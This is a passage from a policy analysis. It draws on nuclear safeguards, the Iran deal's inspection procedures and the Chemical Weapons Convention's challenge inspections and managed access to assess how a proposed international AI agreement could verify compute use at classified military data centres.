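Paragraph 14 exempts a measured quantity of nuclear material from safeguards, and the state must report that quantity even though it need not explain the military details. A military exemption in an AI agreement could copy this by requiring a defence ministry to declare how many chips it had withdrawn from monitoring. The rule that safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use would be much less useful for AI, because research results, unlike uranium, can pass into civilian use without giving inspectors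 anything to measure.

### What the United States offered for inspection

The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) have no duty under the treaty to accept safeguards. States without nuclear weapons complained about this during the negotiations. West Germany and Japan in particular feared that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not their American competitors. In December 1967 President Johnson responded by offering to accept safeguards on all US nuclear activities except those with direct national-security significance.

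The resulting agreement, called a voluntary offer, took effect in 1980. The United States lists the facilities that are eligible for safeguards, the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect, and the United States can remove a facility from the list. The agreement does not prohibit the United States from making nuclear weapons, so inspections there cannot serve their usual purpose of showing that a state has none.

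The United States has listed well over two hundred facilities as open to IAEA inspection, including commercial power reactors, fuel plants and research reactors, but the agency has inspected very few of them. By the 2010s it was regularly inspecting only one, a store at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina that held plutonium no longer needed for weapons. Cost explains much of this, because a day of inspection in a country that may lawfully build nuclear weapons produces far less useful information than a day in one that may not.

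The United States signed its version of the Additional Protocol in 1998 and brought it into force in 2009. It accepted almost the whole model text, whereas the other four nuclear powers accepted only selected parts. The United States agreed to declare activities such as civilian fuel-cycle research and the manufacture of certain nuclear equipment, and to let inspectors visit declared locations at short notice.

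Article 1 of the US Additional Protocol excludes any case in which applying the protocol would give the IAEA access to "activities with direct national security significance to the United States", or to locations and information associated with those activities. The article also entitles the United States to use managed access, admitting inspectors but covering equipment or keeping them out of particular rooms. If the government is unwilling to show even part of such a site, it can use the exclusion instead.

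The article gives the IAEA no procedure for testing a national-security claim, and the United States considers the decision its own. When the Senate consented to the protocol in 2004, it required the president to certify that the rules for using the exclusion and managed access would be ready. Officials make most of these decisions before any inspector asks, by reviewing draft declarations and removing sensitive activities. The United States thus withheld its weapons laboratories, warhead plants and naval fuel work, along with anything at civilian sites that would reveal them.

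Both exemptions have worked as their drafters intended. The United States never promised to open its weapons complex, so using the exemptions breached no commitment, and the offer resolved some of Germany and Japan's commercial grievance. The remaining grievance is political, because inspections are a legal duty for non-nuclear states but largely voluntary for the nuclear powers.

A voluntary offer would be a poor model for an AI agreement. The NPT can work without inspections of American weapons sites because its safeguards are meant to stop additional countries from getting nuclear weapons. An agreement like the MIRI draft would have to restrain the United States and China. If each government chose which data centres to list, the agreement would cover only research they considered unimportant to their security, which is unlikely to include advanced AI research.

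### Twenty-four days to a disputed site in Iran

Under Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with six powers and the European Union, the IAEA could request access to any undeclared location, military or civilian, where it suspected nuclear activity or a breach of the deal. Military sites were therefore not exempt, but inspectors could not enter them on demand. The deal barred requests aimed at interfering with Iranian military or other national-security activities.

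The procedure began with a request for clarification. If Iran's answer did not satisfy the IAEA, the agency could ask for access in writing and give its reasons, and this started a clock:

- For the first 14 days, Iran and the IAEA could agree on a visit or on some other way to resolve the concern.
- If they failed, a Joint Commission of the deal's members had up to 7 days to decide what Iran must do.
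- Iran then had 3 days to do it.

The Commission had eight members: Iran, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU. Five votes were enough to order access, so the Western members could do so even if Iran, Russia and China all objected. If Iran still refused, any other member could take the matter through a dispute process of up to 35 days and then to the UN Security Council. Sanctions would return after 30 more days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any member with a veto could block that vote.

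Critics in 2015 said the 24-day delay would give Iran time to remove evidence. Supporters replied that laboratories can find traces of uranium long after a room has been scrubbed. Such traces would probably reveal work with uranium, but Iran could finish removing a computer model of a warhead, or equipment for testing conventional explosives, well within 24 days. AI research leaves no radioactive residue either, so a similar delay in an AI agreement would be tolerable only if the computers' attested logs stayed intact while the parties argued.

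Supporters could also point out that 24 days was a maximum that applied only when Iran resisted. Under the Additional Protocol, which Iran applied provisionally from January 2016, inspectors normally give a day's notice. The real weakness was that the deal set no deadline for the exchange of questions and answers before the 24-day period began.

The IAEA never publicly invoked the 24-day procedure, so there is no direct evidence of how well it would have worked. In January 2020 the agency asked under the Additional Protocol to visit two undeclared sites. Iran argued that the requests lacked a proper legal basis and refused access until late August, about seven months later. Samples from both sites contained processed uranium that Iran had not declared. The 24-day procedure had already become harder to use by 2020, because the United States had left the deal in 2018, which reduced the reliable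 Western votes on the Commission from five to four.

In Iran, war and withdrawal from commitments did more to end inspections than any exemption in the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran stopped implementing the Additional Protocol and its other commitments under the deal on 23 February 2021 (IAEA, 2025). Inspectors lost access to key Iranian sites in June 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear facilities (nuclear-news, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). They still had no access in October 2026. Before the attacks, the IAEA had calculated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, compared with the deal's limit of 3.67%.

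### Sampling at Parchin

In early 2012, the IAEA asked to see a building at Parchin, a military complex south-east of Tehran. It suspected that the building had housed a chamber for explosive tests relevant to nuclear weapons, probably in the early 2000s. Iran replied that Parchin was a conventional military site with no nuclear material, and therefore outside its safeguards duties. This argument had some force, because Iran was not then applying the Additional Protocol, and the standard safeguards agreement provides for routine inspection mainly where a state has declared nuclear material.

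The two sides settled the matter in July 2015 through a confidential arrangement, separate from the main deal and its 24-day clock. IAEA inspectors normally take environmental samples themselves, by wiping surfaces with cloths that pick up microscopic particles, but at Parchin Iranian technicians took them. Iran said the technicians worked without inspectors present. The IAEA's Director General, Yukiya Amano, said the agency had monitored the process and could vouch for the samples. On 20 September 2015, Amano and the agency's head of safeguards briefly entered the building, where they found signs of recent renovation and no equipment.

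American opponents of the nuclear deal with Iran compared letting Iran take its own samples to letting a suspect collect the evidence. That was a little unfair, since careful monitoring of where a technician wipes and what happens to the cloth can make it very difficult to swap samples. But because the arrangement was secret, outsiders could not judge how careful the monitoring was. It is also hard to see what military secret the unusual procedure protected, since inspectors could have taken the same samples without learning much more about Iran's conventional weapons.

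The laboratory found two particles of what appeared to be processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. The IAEA nevertheless concluded in its final assessment in December 2015 that the rest of its evidence did not support Iran's claim that the building had stored chemicals for making explosives. The agency also said that extensive work at the site since February 2012 had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened.

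Among the cases here, observers have good reason to suspect that a state's legal objections hid a breach only at Parchin and the two sites from 2020. At Parchin the suspicion remains unproven. The Board closed its inquiry two weeks after the assessment without establishing what the building had been for, and the closure allowed the deal to take effect.

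## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention open secret sites to inspectors?

Nuclear inspectors have usually had to bargain for entry to military sites, but the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member have inspectors sent to any site on another member's territory, including army bases. To protect its secrets, the host may cover up certain things once the inspectors arrive, under detailed rules.

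The convention came into force in 1997 and had 193 members in December 2025, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, which include any toxic chemical not held for a permitted purpose. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections, most of which are routine visits to sites that states have declared. In a chapter of *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, edited by Thakur and Haru (2006), the lawyer Masahiko Asada explains that these visits are not enough because a state that wanted to make illegal weapons might well do so at a site it had not declared. Challenge inspections are meant to reach such sites.

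### Why negotiators rejected a military exclusion

Excluding military sites would have made the convention almost useless against the most likely violators, since it is armies that fill and store chemical shells. In 1984 the American vice-president, George Bush, presented a draft treaty that included challenge inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union had not yet exchanged even routine inspections under any disarmament treaty, and many people assumed that the Soviets would refuse. But in 1987 the Soviet government accepted the principle. Western governments then had to think harder about letting Soviet inspectors into their own bases, which held many secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

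By 1991 Western enthusiasm had faded. That July the United States, joined by Britain, Australia and Japan, proposed rules that gave states more room to limit inspectors' access. A British member of parliament asked whether the government still supported inspections "anytime, anywhere, without right of refusal". The minister replied only that "intrusive" inspections would be essential (Hansard, 1991).

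The final text is a compromise. No type of site is exempt, a state has no right to refuse an inspection, and there is no limit on how many inspections it may request or receive. In return, the host can negotiate how much inspectors see, under rules called managed access. The United States also insisted on a clause that takes account of constitutional limits on searches, and it strongly opposed letting the OPCW's governing bodies rule on whether a state had broken the convention. The text therefore requires the Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, only to "address" any concerns about compliance.

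In 1989 Britain also proposed a milder kind of inspection, called "ad hoc", which would have let a state send inspectors to another state's civil or military sites without alleging a breach. Asada reports that developing countries rejected the proposal because it looked too much like a challenge inspection and would have meant more visits to their factories. As a result, a state that wants inspectors to visit an undeclared site normally has to make something close to an accusation.

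### From the request to the gate

Article IX of the convention and Part X of its Verification Annex, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces in *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, set out the procedure. The requesting state writes to the Executive Council and to the OPCW's Director-General. It names the country, the airport or other point of entry, the size and type of site, and an observer who will accompany the inspectors. It must explain which provisions it thinks the other state may have broken and what information led to its suspicion. It can withhold the site's exact location until shortly before the inspectors travel.

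The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention. Stopping it requires the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31 out of 41. Asada calls this a "red light" procedure because the inspection goes ahead unless the Council acts. Abstaining or missing the meeting therefore has the same effect as voting for the inspection, and 11 members doing so is enough for it to proceed. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both sit on the Council, only 39 votes remain, and nine abstentions or absences are enough.

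This threshold is hard for the accused state and its allies to reach. By contrast, the MIRI draft's unanimity rule would apparently let either founding government block an inspection of itself.

Once the inspection has survived the Council, the deadlines run from the team's arrival at the point of entry:

| Hours after arrival | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before | The inspected state has learned which site the team will visit |
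| 12 | The state has begun recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The state has accepted the proposed perimeter or offered another |
| 36 | The team has reached the perimeter and can start monitoring the exits |
| 108 | The state has given access inside the requested perimeter |
| 192 | The inspection has ended, if access began at hour 108 and nobody agreed to extend it |

The perimeter is the line around the area that inspectors may enter. The requesting state draws it at least ten metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. If the host objects, it can propose an alternative, which becomes final if the two sides don't agree within 72 hours at the site. The 108-hour limit consists of those 72 hours plus the 36 allowed for reaching the site.

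In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden expects a hostile host to propose a much narrower perimeter than the one requested. The Annex does not permit this, because the alternative perimeter must contain the whole requested area. A host can only propose a larger one, which may keep inspectors further from sensitive buildings while they wait and give them more ground to search afterwards.

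Before the inspectors arrive, the host must record the vehicles leaving the site. Asada considers this record worthless if the state intends to hide evidence. Once the inspectors arrive, they log, photograph and film the traffic themselves, and may search departing vehicles under managed access, though not people or private cars. They can also take wipes and samples of air, soil and waste water in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter.

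A state may have about 120 hours to prepare, including the notice period. Asada cites arms-control specialists who find this tolerable because traces of chemical agents remain in reaction vessels even after extensive cleaning. This is a good argument in the case of production plants, if inspectors can reach the vessels, but as with the 24-day delay in Iran, it does not apply to documents. The access period lasts at most 84 hours, day and night, unless the host agrees to more.

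### What a state may hide and what it must still show

Paragraphs 38 to 50 of Part X govern inspections inside the perimeter. Paragraph 38 requires the host to provide access to the area, but leaves the "extent and nature" of access to each particular place for negotiation. Paragraph 41 requires the host to allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account any constitutional duties concerning property or searches. The host may take any measures necessary to protect national security, but may not use these provisions to conceal a breach of the convention.

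The ban on concealment would achieve little by itself, because inspectors outside a locked room cannot tell whether it holds a radar or a nerve-agent plant. Paragraphs 42 and 49 therefore require a host that gives less than full access to make "every reasonable effort" to clear up the suspicion by other means. This duty extends to any building, object, container or vehicle that the host has covered or closed off. Paragraph 50 suggests lifting part of a cover, or letting inspectors look into a room from its entrance.

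Paragraph 48 lists ways for the host to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The list is not exhaustive:

- Staff can remove sensitive papers, log off computers and turn off data displays.
- They can put covers, known as shrouds, over equipment, stores and displays.
- They can restrict the analysis of samples to whether chemicals on the convention's lists, or their breakdown products, are present.
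- They can ask inspectors to choose a set number or percentage of buildings, or of rooms within a sensitive building. This is called random selective access.
- In exceptional cases, they can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

Under paragraphs 44 and 45, inspectors may collect only facts relevant to the suspicion and should begin with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable. The host can identify what it considers sensitive at the initial briefing and can propose changes to the inspection plan at any stage.

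On paper, the right to protect national security covers only measures that are necessary, not any measure the host considers necessary. But nobody on site can overrule the host. Inspectors can respond through their report, which must assess how much access and cooperation they received and whether it let them do their job. The host can comment on the draft and ask that confidential material not be circulated, but the OPCW decides whether to accept its changes. A host that hides too much therefore risks an unfavourable report and any action the Council takes in response.

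The restriction on sampling can hide violations, because the convention also bans unlisted chemicals if a state holds them as weapons, and an analysis limited to the lists will not report them. The Novichok nerve agents, one of which poisoned Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Britain in 2018, were already illegal as weapons, but Bertha (2021), in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that they joined the lists only in June 2020.

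### A shrouded object in a missile factory

Suppose one state suspects another of filling warheads with nerve agent in an assembly hall at a missile factory. The hall actually contains a secret guidance system. Before the inspectors arrive, the managers decide that they only need to hide the system's shape and circuits. They cover it with canvas, log off the computers and lock away the drawings.

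The managers first offer a view from the doorway. The inspectors see a covered object about four metres long, big enough to be filling equipment, and say they can't rule that out from there. The managers then let one inspector walk around the object and lift a corner of the canvas, revealing cables and a metal frame but no tanks or pipes. They also show that the hall has no sealed work area or special air filters, which workers would need to handle nerve agent safely. Finally, they let the team wipe the floor and a ventilation duct, on condition that the analysis reports only whether listed agents or their breakdown products are present, and the analysis finds none.

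The inspectors now have several independent reasons to think that nobody filled warheads in the hall, but they still don't know how the guidance system works. If the managers had allowed only the view from the doorway, they would have had to give the team other convincing evidence. Without it, the inspectors would have reported that a large object remained unexplained.

Managed access works well here because the secret and the suspected violation have different physical signs. Inspectors can look for tanks, filters and chemical traces without learning anything important about missile guidance. Managed access would be much harder if the secret were a new chemical process, because the evidence that cleared the factory might also reveal the process.

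### What practice inspections have shown

States began testing these ideas before they had finished the treaty. Canada and the Netherlands submitted a report on a joint trial in January 1991, and Spain submitted one on its own trial in 1992, according to document lists from the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva. Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had held practice inspections by 2002.

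*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) gives the fullest account of the lessons, reporting on a workshop of 28 experts in Washington. John Walker of the British Foreign Office told the workshop that trials at British government sites had found no building too sensitive to allow inspectors some form of access. This is strong evidence that military sites don't need a complete exclusion, although careful preparation was essential and Britain chose the sites.

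Some other lessons were about behaviour. Hosts who seemed too helpful made inspectors suspect that someone was leading them. In one British exercise, the person playing the accuser's observer had orders to gather intelligence, so the hosts confined the observer to a small room. The observer then called a press conference and accused them of hiding essential information. At American military sites, the opening briefings tended to be as uninformative as possible. In Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about three-quarters of what they heard.

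The workshop worked through an imaginary inspection of a large chemical complex. Thirty inspectors came to a three-storey laboratory where the host was doing confidential government work. The host let them into five of the 15 rooms, but they had to pick the five at random by room number. All five were empty. On the way out, the team leader noticed what looked like a high-security area and asked to see it. The host refused, arguing that the rules of random access covered only the rooms already drawn.

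Several participants thought this a misuse of the technique, and the arithmetic supports them. If the host was doing forbidden work in one of the 15 rooms, a random draw of five had only a one-in-three chance of finding it. Random selection is much better suited to a row of similar storage bunkers. If three of 15 bunkers held illegal shells, a random draw of five would have about a 74% chance of including at least one of them. For the laboratory, these participants would have let the inspectors walk through the whole building with the doors open and then choose five rooms to examine closely. The treaty wording helps their case, because it refers to buildings of the inspectors' choice.

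Sampling was also slow. The OPCW estimated that a team could realistically collect and analyse only five to seven samples on site during the whole inspection. The OPCW also requires software that hides some results to protect commercial secrets. At the strictest setting, the chemist learns whether a chemical from the most restricted list is present but not which one, and cannot tell whether the machine is working properly. Workshop participants proposed showing the inspectors full results while the host's staff watched the analysis.

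In the imaginary case, the team found no listed chemicals but left with unanswered questions, and the host's deputy foreign minister declared the request frivolous. Most real trials used around ten inspectors, far fewer than a large site would need, and the trials took place in countries that wanted them to succeed. They are fairly convincing evidence that a host can protect its secrets, but much weaker evidence that inspectors would find a violation the host was determined to hide.

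### American refusal powers

The United States obtained a national-security exclusion in the text of its nuclear inspection protocol. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such exclusion, but Congress created a similar one in domestic law. Section 307 of the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets the president deny a request to inspect any American facility after determining that the inspection may threaten national security interests. The clause is self-judging, meaning that the president alone decides whether the threat exists.

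The clause does not change the United States' obligations to other countries. Asada argues that passing the law broke no obligation, but that refusing an inspection would breach the convention. Under a long-standing rule of international law, a state cannot use its own law to excuse breaking a treaty. The constitutional wording in paragraph 41 gives some flexibility over searches, for example if officials cannot get a warrant in time, but it does not give a president a general right to refuse inspections.

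American law also forbids sending samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad. The Senate had already made this a condition of ratification in 1997. The OPCW can normally send samples to approved laboratories in several countries, which makes the results more credible because no single government controls the work. The main approved laboratories in the United States belong to the federal government. If inspectors took samples from an American military base, other states would have to trust the American government's own laboratories or rely on the few tests possible on site.

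These provisions probably did more harm as an example to other countries than good for American security, since managed access already protects unrelated secrets. There is little direct evidence of that harm. The journal Disarmament Diplomacy wrote that American delays in meeting obligations under the convention had caused a "ripple effect" of problems elsewhere, but that criticism was about lateness in general rather than these provisions. No challenge inspection has ever tested the president's power.

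### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

Robert Mathews recalls in the book edited by Thakur and Haru that in 1992 some people expected at least three or four requests for challenge inspections a year. As of July 2025, no member had requested one since 1997 (OPCW, 2025), and no later request appears to have become public by December 2026.

Countries have held back from requesting inspections even when they suspected violations. In 2003 the United States told a conference of the convention's members that it believed Iran had stockpiled chemical weapons, but it didn't request an inspection. Iran denied the charge and accused the United States of violations in return. Tucker adds that Cuba had accused the United States of breaking the convention at its Guantánamo Bay naval base, also without requesting an inspection.

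Asada offers several explanations for American restraint. A request for an inspection might provoke a retaliatory one, which would force the president to choose between admitting inspectors and breaking the convention. It could reveal intelligence sources, because the accuser must explain its suspicion. It might also damage relations with the accused country. These risks are real, but they explain the caution of the United States better than that of the other members, many of which have few military secrets and little to fear from a retaliatory inspection.

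Every potential accuser has reason to fear an inconclusive result. If inspectors find nothing, the public may conclude that the accused state is innocent, even if the inspectors never reached the right room. Participants in the Washington workshop thought a violator would almost certainly keep inspectors away from decisive evidence, because refusing to cooperate would hurt it less than getting caught. They therefore wanted governments to lower expectations and present an inspection as a way to clarify a concern. This becomes harder the longer states wait. Bertha points out that the first challenge inspection would now attract enormous political and media attention, and that a failure could discredit the whole procedure.

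States also disagree about when they may request a challenge inspection. China and India, among others, have treated it as a last resort, to be used after consultations have failed. The European Union reads the text as encouraging consultation without requiring it. The EU has the better legal argument, because the negotiators changed "shall" to "should, whenever possible" in the relevant paragraph, as Greengarden recounts. Still, a state that skipped consultation would probably suffer politically.

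Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, but reports of further chemical attacks soon followed. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes how the Director-General set up two special teams, one to investigate the attacks and the other to check Syria's declaration of its weapons. Both worked with the Syrian government's consent. Members did not request a formal challenge inspection, apparently because they thought it too risky politically and feared that a badly executed one would damage the mechanism itself.

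Syria's consent allowed the teams to start work, but it also gave Syria influence over their terms. According to Trapp, the arrangements depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support, which exposed the teams to accusations of bias. Scoop's *Syria Signals Renewed Cooperation On Chemical Weapons Destruction* reports that from 2014 on, the OPCW could not confirm that the old government's declaration was accurate and complete. Real progress came only after that government fell in December 2024. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW about undeclared items, which inspectors visited in 2026 by arrangement with the new authorities (OPCW, 2026).

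Members had an even stronger power in Syria. In 2013 the Executive Council told the OPCW to inspect any site that a member named as part of the Syrian chemical weapons programme, unless the Director-General thought it unwarranted or consultations resolved the matter. The Council could not vote to stop such an inspection. No member used this power either. The blocking vote therefore cannot explain why states held back, and removing it from the ordinary procedure would probably change little.

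Greengarden argues that the United States should have requested a challenge inspection of the Barzah research centre near Damascus in April 2018 instead of bombing it. A challenge inspection would have been faster than the OPCW's earlier visits there. In 2017, Syria admitted inspectors more than five weeks after first hearing of an inspection. But inspectors had already been to Barzah twice and found nothing wrong, so a third visit might well have ended the same way. Syria might also have refused to let the team in.

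Britain has long argued that challenge inspections would deter violations better if states used them fairly regularly. India has replied that entering someone else's house should not become a routine activity. Asada suggested in 2006 that two friendly states could start the practice, with one requesting an inspection of the other to settle a minor technical question, but no pair of allies seems to have tried this.

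## Could managed access work in a classified data centre?

Managed access is harder in a classified data centre than in a missile factory. The factory's managers can show that it holds no nerve agent without revealing how its missiles work. A data centre's chips could analyse satellite images one week and train a forbidden model the next, and the two jobs look much alike from outside the racks.

### What an uninspected site could do

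A military data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents would be small compared with the largest commercial sites. If its chips ran at 40% of their top speed, it would perform 1,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4, or about 4 × 10^17, operations a second. At that rate it would reach 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's ceiling for training, in about 29 days, and 10^21 FLOP in about 42 minutes.

The smaller figure matters because a lot of useful AI research needs no more than that. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 technical improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the computing behind the papers that introduced them. About half would have been possible with no more computing than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, or on hardware no faster than eight H100s. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier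 AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts the first of these limits at around 10^21 FLOP. The experiments that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which the example site could perform in under two minutes.

These figures probably understate how much compute research needs. Barnett counted published experiments, so the figures omit failed attempts, many of the later tests that showed an idea still worked in a large model, and discoveries that closed companies kept to themselves. According to Scher, practitioners find that many ideas do well in small experiments and then scale poorly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly describes past algorithmic progress as largely biased towards large scales.

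The computing used to develop new ideas has also grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued until 2028, the median innovation (leaving aside those that need almost no computing) would take about 10^24 FLOP, a month's work for the example site. But researchers short of computing would adapt, and both studies suggest that limits could shift effort towards methods suited to small runs. In a month, the site could complete about a thousand experiments at 10^21 FLOP instead of one at 10^24.

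### Classified AI computing in 2026

Public information about classified computing comes mostly from American contract announcements, and China publishes very little about its own. In May 2026 the Pentagon cleared eight companies' AI for networks that hold secret data and for its most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026). Seven of them are OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection, according to DW. The eighth, Oracle, has ten cloud regions for the US government and its customers, at security levels that include Top Secret. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work from Anthropic's models to competitors' models.

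Much of the hardware has yet to be built. Amazon plans to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for government customers, across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions (GovCloud handles sensitive work below those levels). It has also launched a cloud for contractors' classified work (Konkel 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*). CoreWeave, which rents chips to AI companies, will install its platform in sealed facilities for intelligence and defence agencies (Constantin 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). Private developers will build data centres on army land in Texas and Utah under 50-year leases (Bloomberg Government 2026, *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases*).

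El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, already simulates nuclear weapons. LLNL (2026) gives its peak performance as 2.79 × 10^18 calculations a second, at the high precision that physics requires. Tom's Hardware reported in 2024 that the laboratory would move it to a classified network after final benchmarks. The reference page *El Capitan* lists 45,056 AMD processors and a peak power draw of 34.8 megawatts. At the lower precision that AI training uses, each processor is about as fast as an H100. Running at 40% of its peak speed at that precision, El Capitan would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 16 hours. If Amazon's planned data centres used as much power per unit of computing, 1% of their 1.3 gigawatts would supply roughly 17,000 H100-equivalents, before allowing for cooling.

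The announcements mostly concern running commercial models on classified data, and none of this shows that anyone is training advanced models in secret. However, Fortune (2026) mentions a report that the Pentagon had also discussed training models on secret data. Outsiders may soon know less about the Pentagon's work on AI. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, after President Trump ordered a new name for the Pentagon's AI office, experts urged it to share as much with the public as it used to.

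### Lighter access under the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft would cover all these sites. Its definition of a covered cluster expressly includes every supercomputer, so El Capitan would count. Article VII(5) lets the Technical Body vary its checks according to how likely a site is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. At a more sensitive site, foreign inspectors might get less physical access and rely more on automated methods. Scher and colleagues included this flexibility to make the agreement more acceptable to armed forces and intelligence agencies, some of which have big data centres unrelated to AI. They concede that unequal treatment could seem unfair and so weaken the agreement.

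Article VII(5) sets no minimum level of access. The draft relies instead on its shutdown rule, Article VII(3), under which a host that leaves inspectors in doubt loses the use of its hardware. This gives hosts a stronger reason to cooperate than the Chemical Weapons Convention does, since a host that hides too much from chemical inspectors risks mainly a bad report. However, either founding government can veto the Technical Body's decisions, which makes the threat of a shutdown less credible.

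Two other duties seem harder for a secret agency to accept, and Article VII(5) doesn't relax them. Governments must register the location, type and number of chips in every covered cluster, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. For training above 10^22 FLOP, they must also give the Technical Body supervised access to all the code and data, and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. As written, an American intelligence agency that wanted to train a medium-sized model on intercepted messages would need a Chinese inspector in its own building to approve the training. Governments would almost certainly try to change this clause, and the easiest change would be an outright military exclusion.

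Article X adds challenge inspections, which would mainly serve to investigate suspicious sites that nobody had declared. They follow the chemical model in outline but differ in most details:

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft, Article X |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours | Needs the consent of every Executive Council member, at first the United States and China |
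| Time until access | Up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country | 24 hours after the Council calls for the inspection |
| Number allowed | No limit | 20 a year in each party's territory |
| Choice of inspectors | The OPCW chooses from a list; a state can reject names only in advance | The accuser and the accused must both approve the team |
| Checks at the exits | Vehicles, but not people or private cars | People and vehicles |
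| Protection of secrets | A list of techniques, with a duty to answer the suspicion by other means | Inspectors must protect sensitive information and report only what is relevant |

The shorter deadline suits digital evidence, but the 24 hours start only once the Council has agreed, and the article sets no deadline for that.

The last row of the table shows a more important gap. The draft specifies when a state must open a site but not how much it must show inside. A host could let the team in, cover or close whatever it liked, and argue that it had granted access. The chemical weapons rule that a host must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion would fit here with little change, although it is harder to say what counts as a reasonable effort in a data centre.

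### Chemical techniques in a computer hall

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host may put away sensitive papers and log off its computers. Inspectors lose little by this in a chemical plant, where the evidence is in pipes, filters and residues. In a data centre, the evidence is the programs running on the chips, the records of earlier jobs and the researchers' notes. With the computers logged off, inspectors would find the same racks, noise and warm air whether the chips were training a forbidden model or forecasting the weather. Scher expects restricted research to leave a paper trail, because researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and results, but inspectors can't use that trail if the host may lock up every document.

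Shrouds do less harm, because the outside of a server is rarely a great secret and inspectors looking at the hardware mainly need to know how many chips there are, what type they are and how they are connected. A cover that hid a piece of radio equipment but left the chips and network cables visible would not stop them from learning this.

A single inspector could also do some tasks, such as reading a power meter or checking a seal. Admitting only one limits how many foreigners learn about the site, but one person could not review the software of a large data centre in the time available.

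Restricted analysis of samples is the technique most worth copying, since inspectors learn only the answer to a narrow question. In chemical inspections, it misses agents that aren't on the list. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by listing what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. Training above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on the Technical Body's whitelist, so reviewers can flag any other method without knowing in advance what to look for. Smaller runs are exempt from the whitelist, and many of the experiments in Barnett's study were below the threshold.

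Random selective access is more likely to catch a violation that occupies more of the site. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers, and inspectors choose 20 servers at random. If a forbidden training run occupies 1,000 chips, or 125 servers, the inspectors have about an 88% chance of choosing at least one of them. If a forbidden experiment occupies one server of eight chips, the chance is 1.6%, and the experiment might be over before they arrive. Random selection needs no new technology and reveals little to inspectors, but they still need a way to find out what the chosen servers have been doing.

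As in the missile factory, all these techniques work best when the secret and the violation look different. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) give an example from a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, although the two looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, which caused little disruption. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable measurement for detecting harmful outcomes before they occur. That seems right about predicting what a model will do, but checking how much computing took place is easier because inspectors can measure the electricity chips use and the data they exchange.

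### Measuring power and network traffic

A busy chip draws much more power than an idle one, so readings from a meter on a computer hall's power supply can be used to estimate the most computing that could have happened there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes how inspectors could use this for "compute accounting". The operator declares every job, and inspectors check that the declarations are accurate. They then subtract the computing those jobs needed from the total that the sensors indicate. The remainder is the most computing that a violation could have used.

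The 1,000-chip site has 720,000 chip-hours available over 30 days. Suppose inspectors can account for 97% of them. At 40% of top speed, the remaining 21,600 chip-hours amount to about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. This is a small fraction of 10^24 FLOP, so the inspectors could rule out a banned training run from scratch, but it is enough for thirty experiments at 10^21 FLOP. To rule out even one of those experiments, they would have to account for about 99.9% of the site's chip-hours. Baker and colleagues are fairly hopeful that verification can work, but they limit their analysis to the use of thousands of chips over several months.

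A power meter is less useful for identifying what kind of work the chips did. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be difficult to classify jobs by their power use if a government were trying to mislead inspectors. Temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could record the power use of known jobs, but a classified site would want to avoid giving that access.

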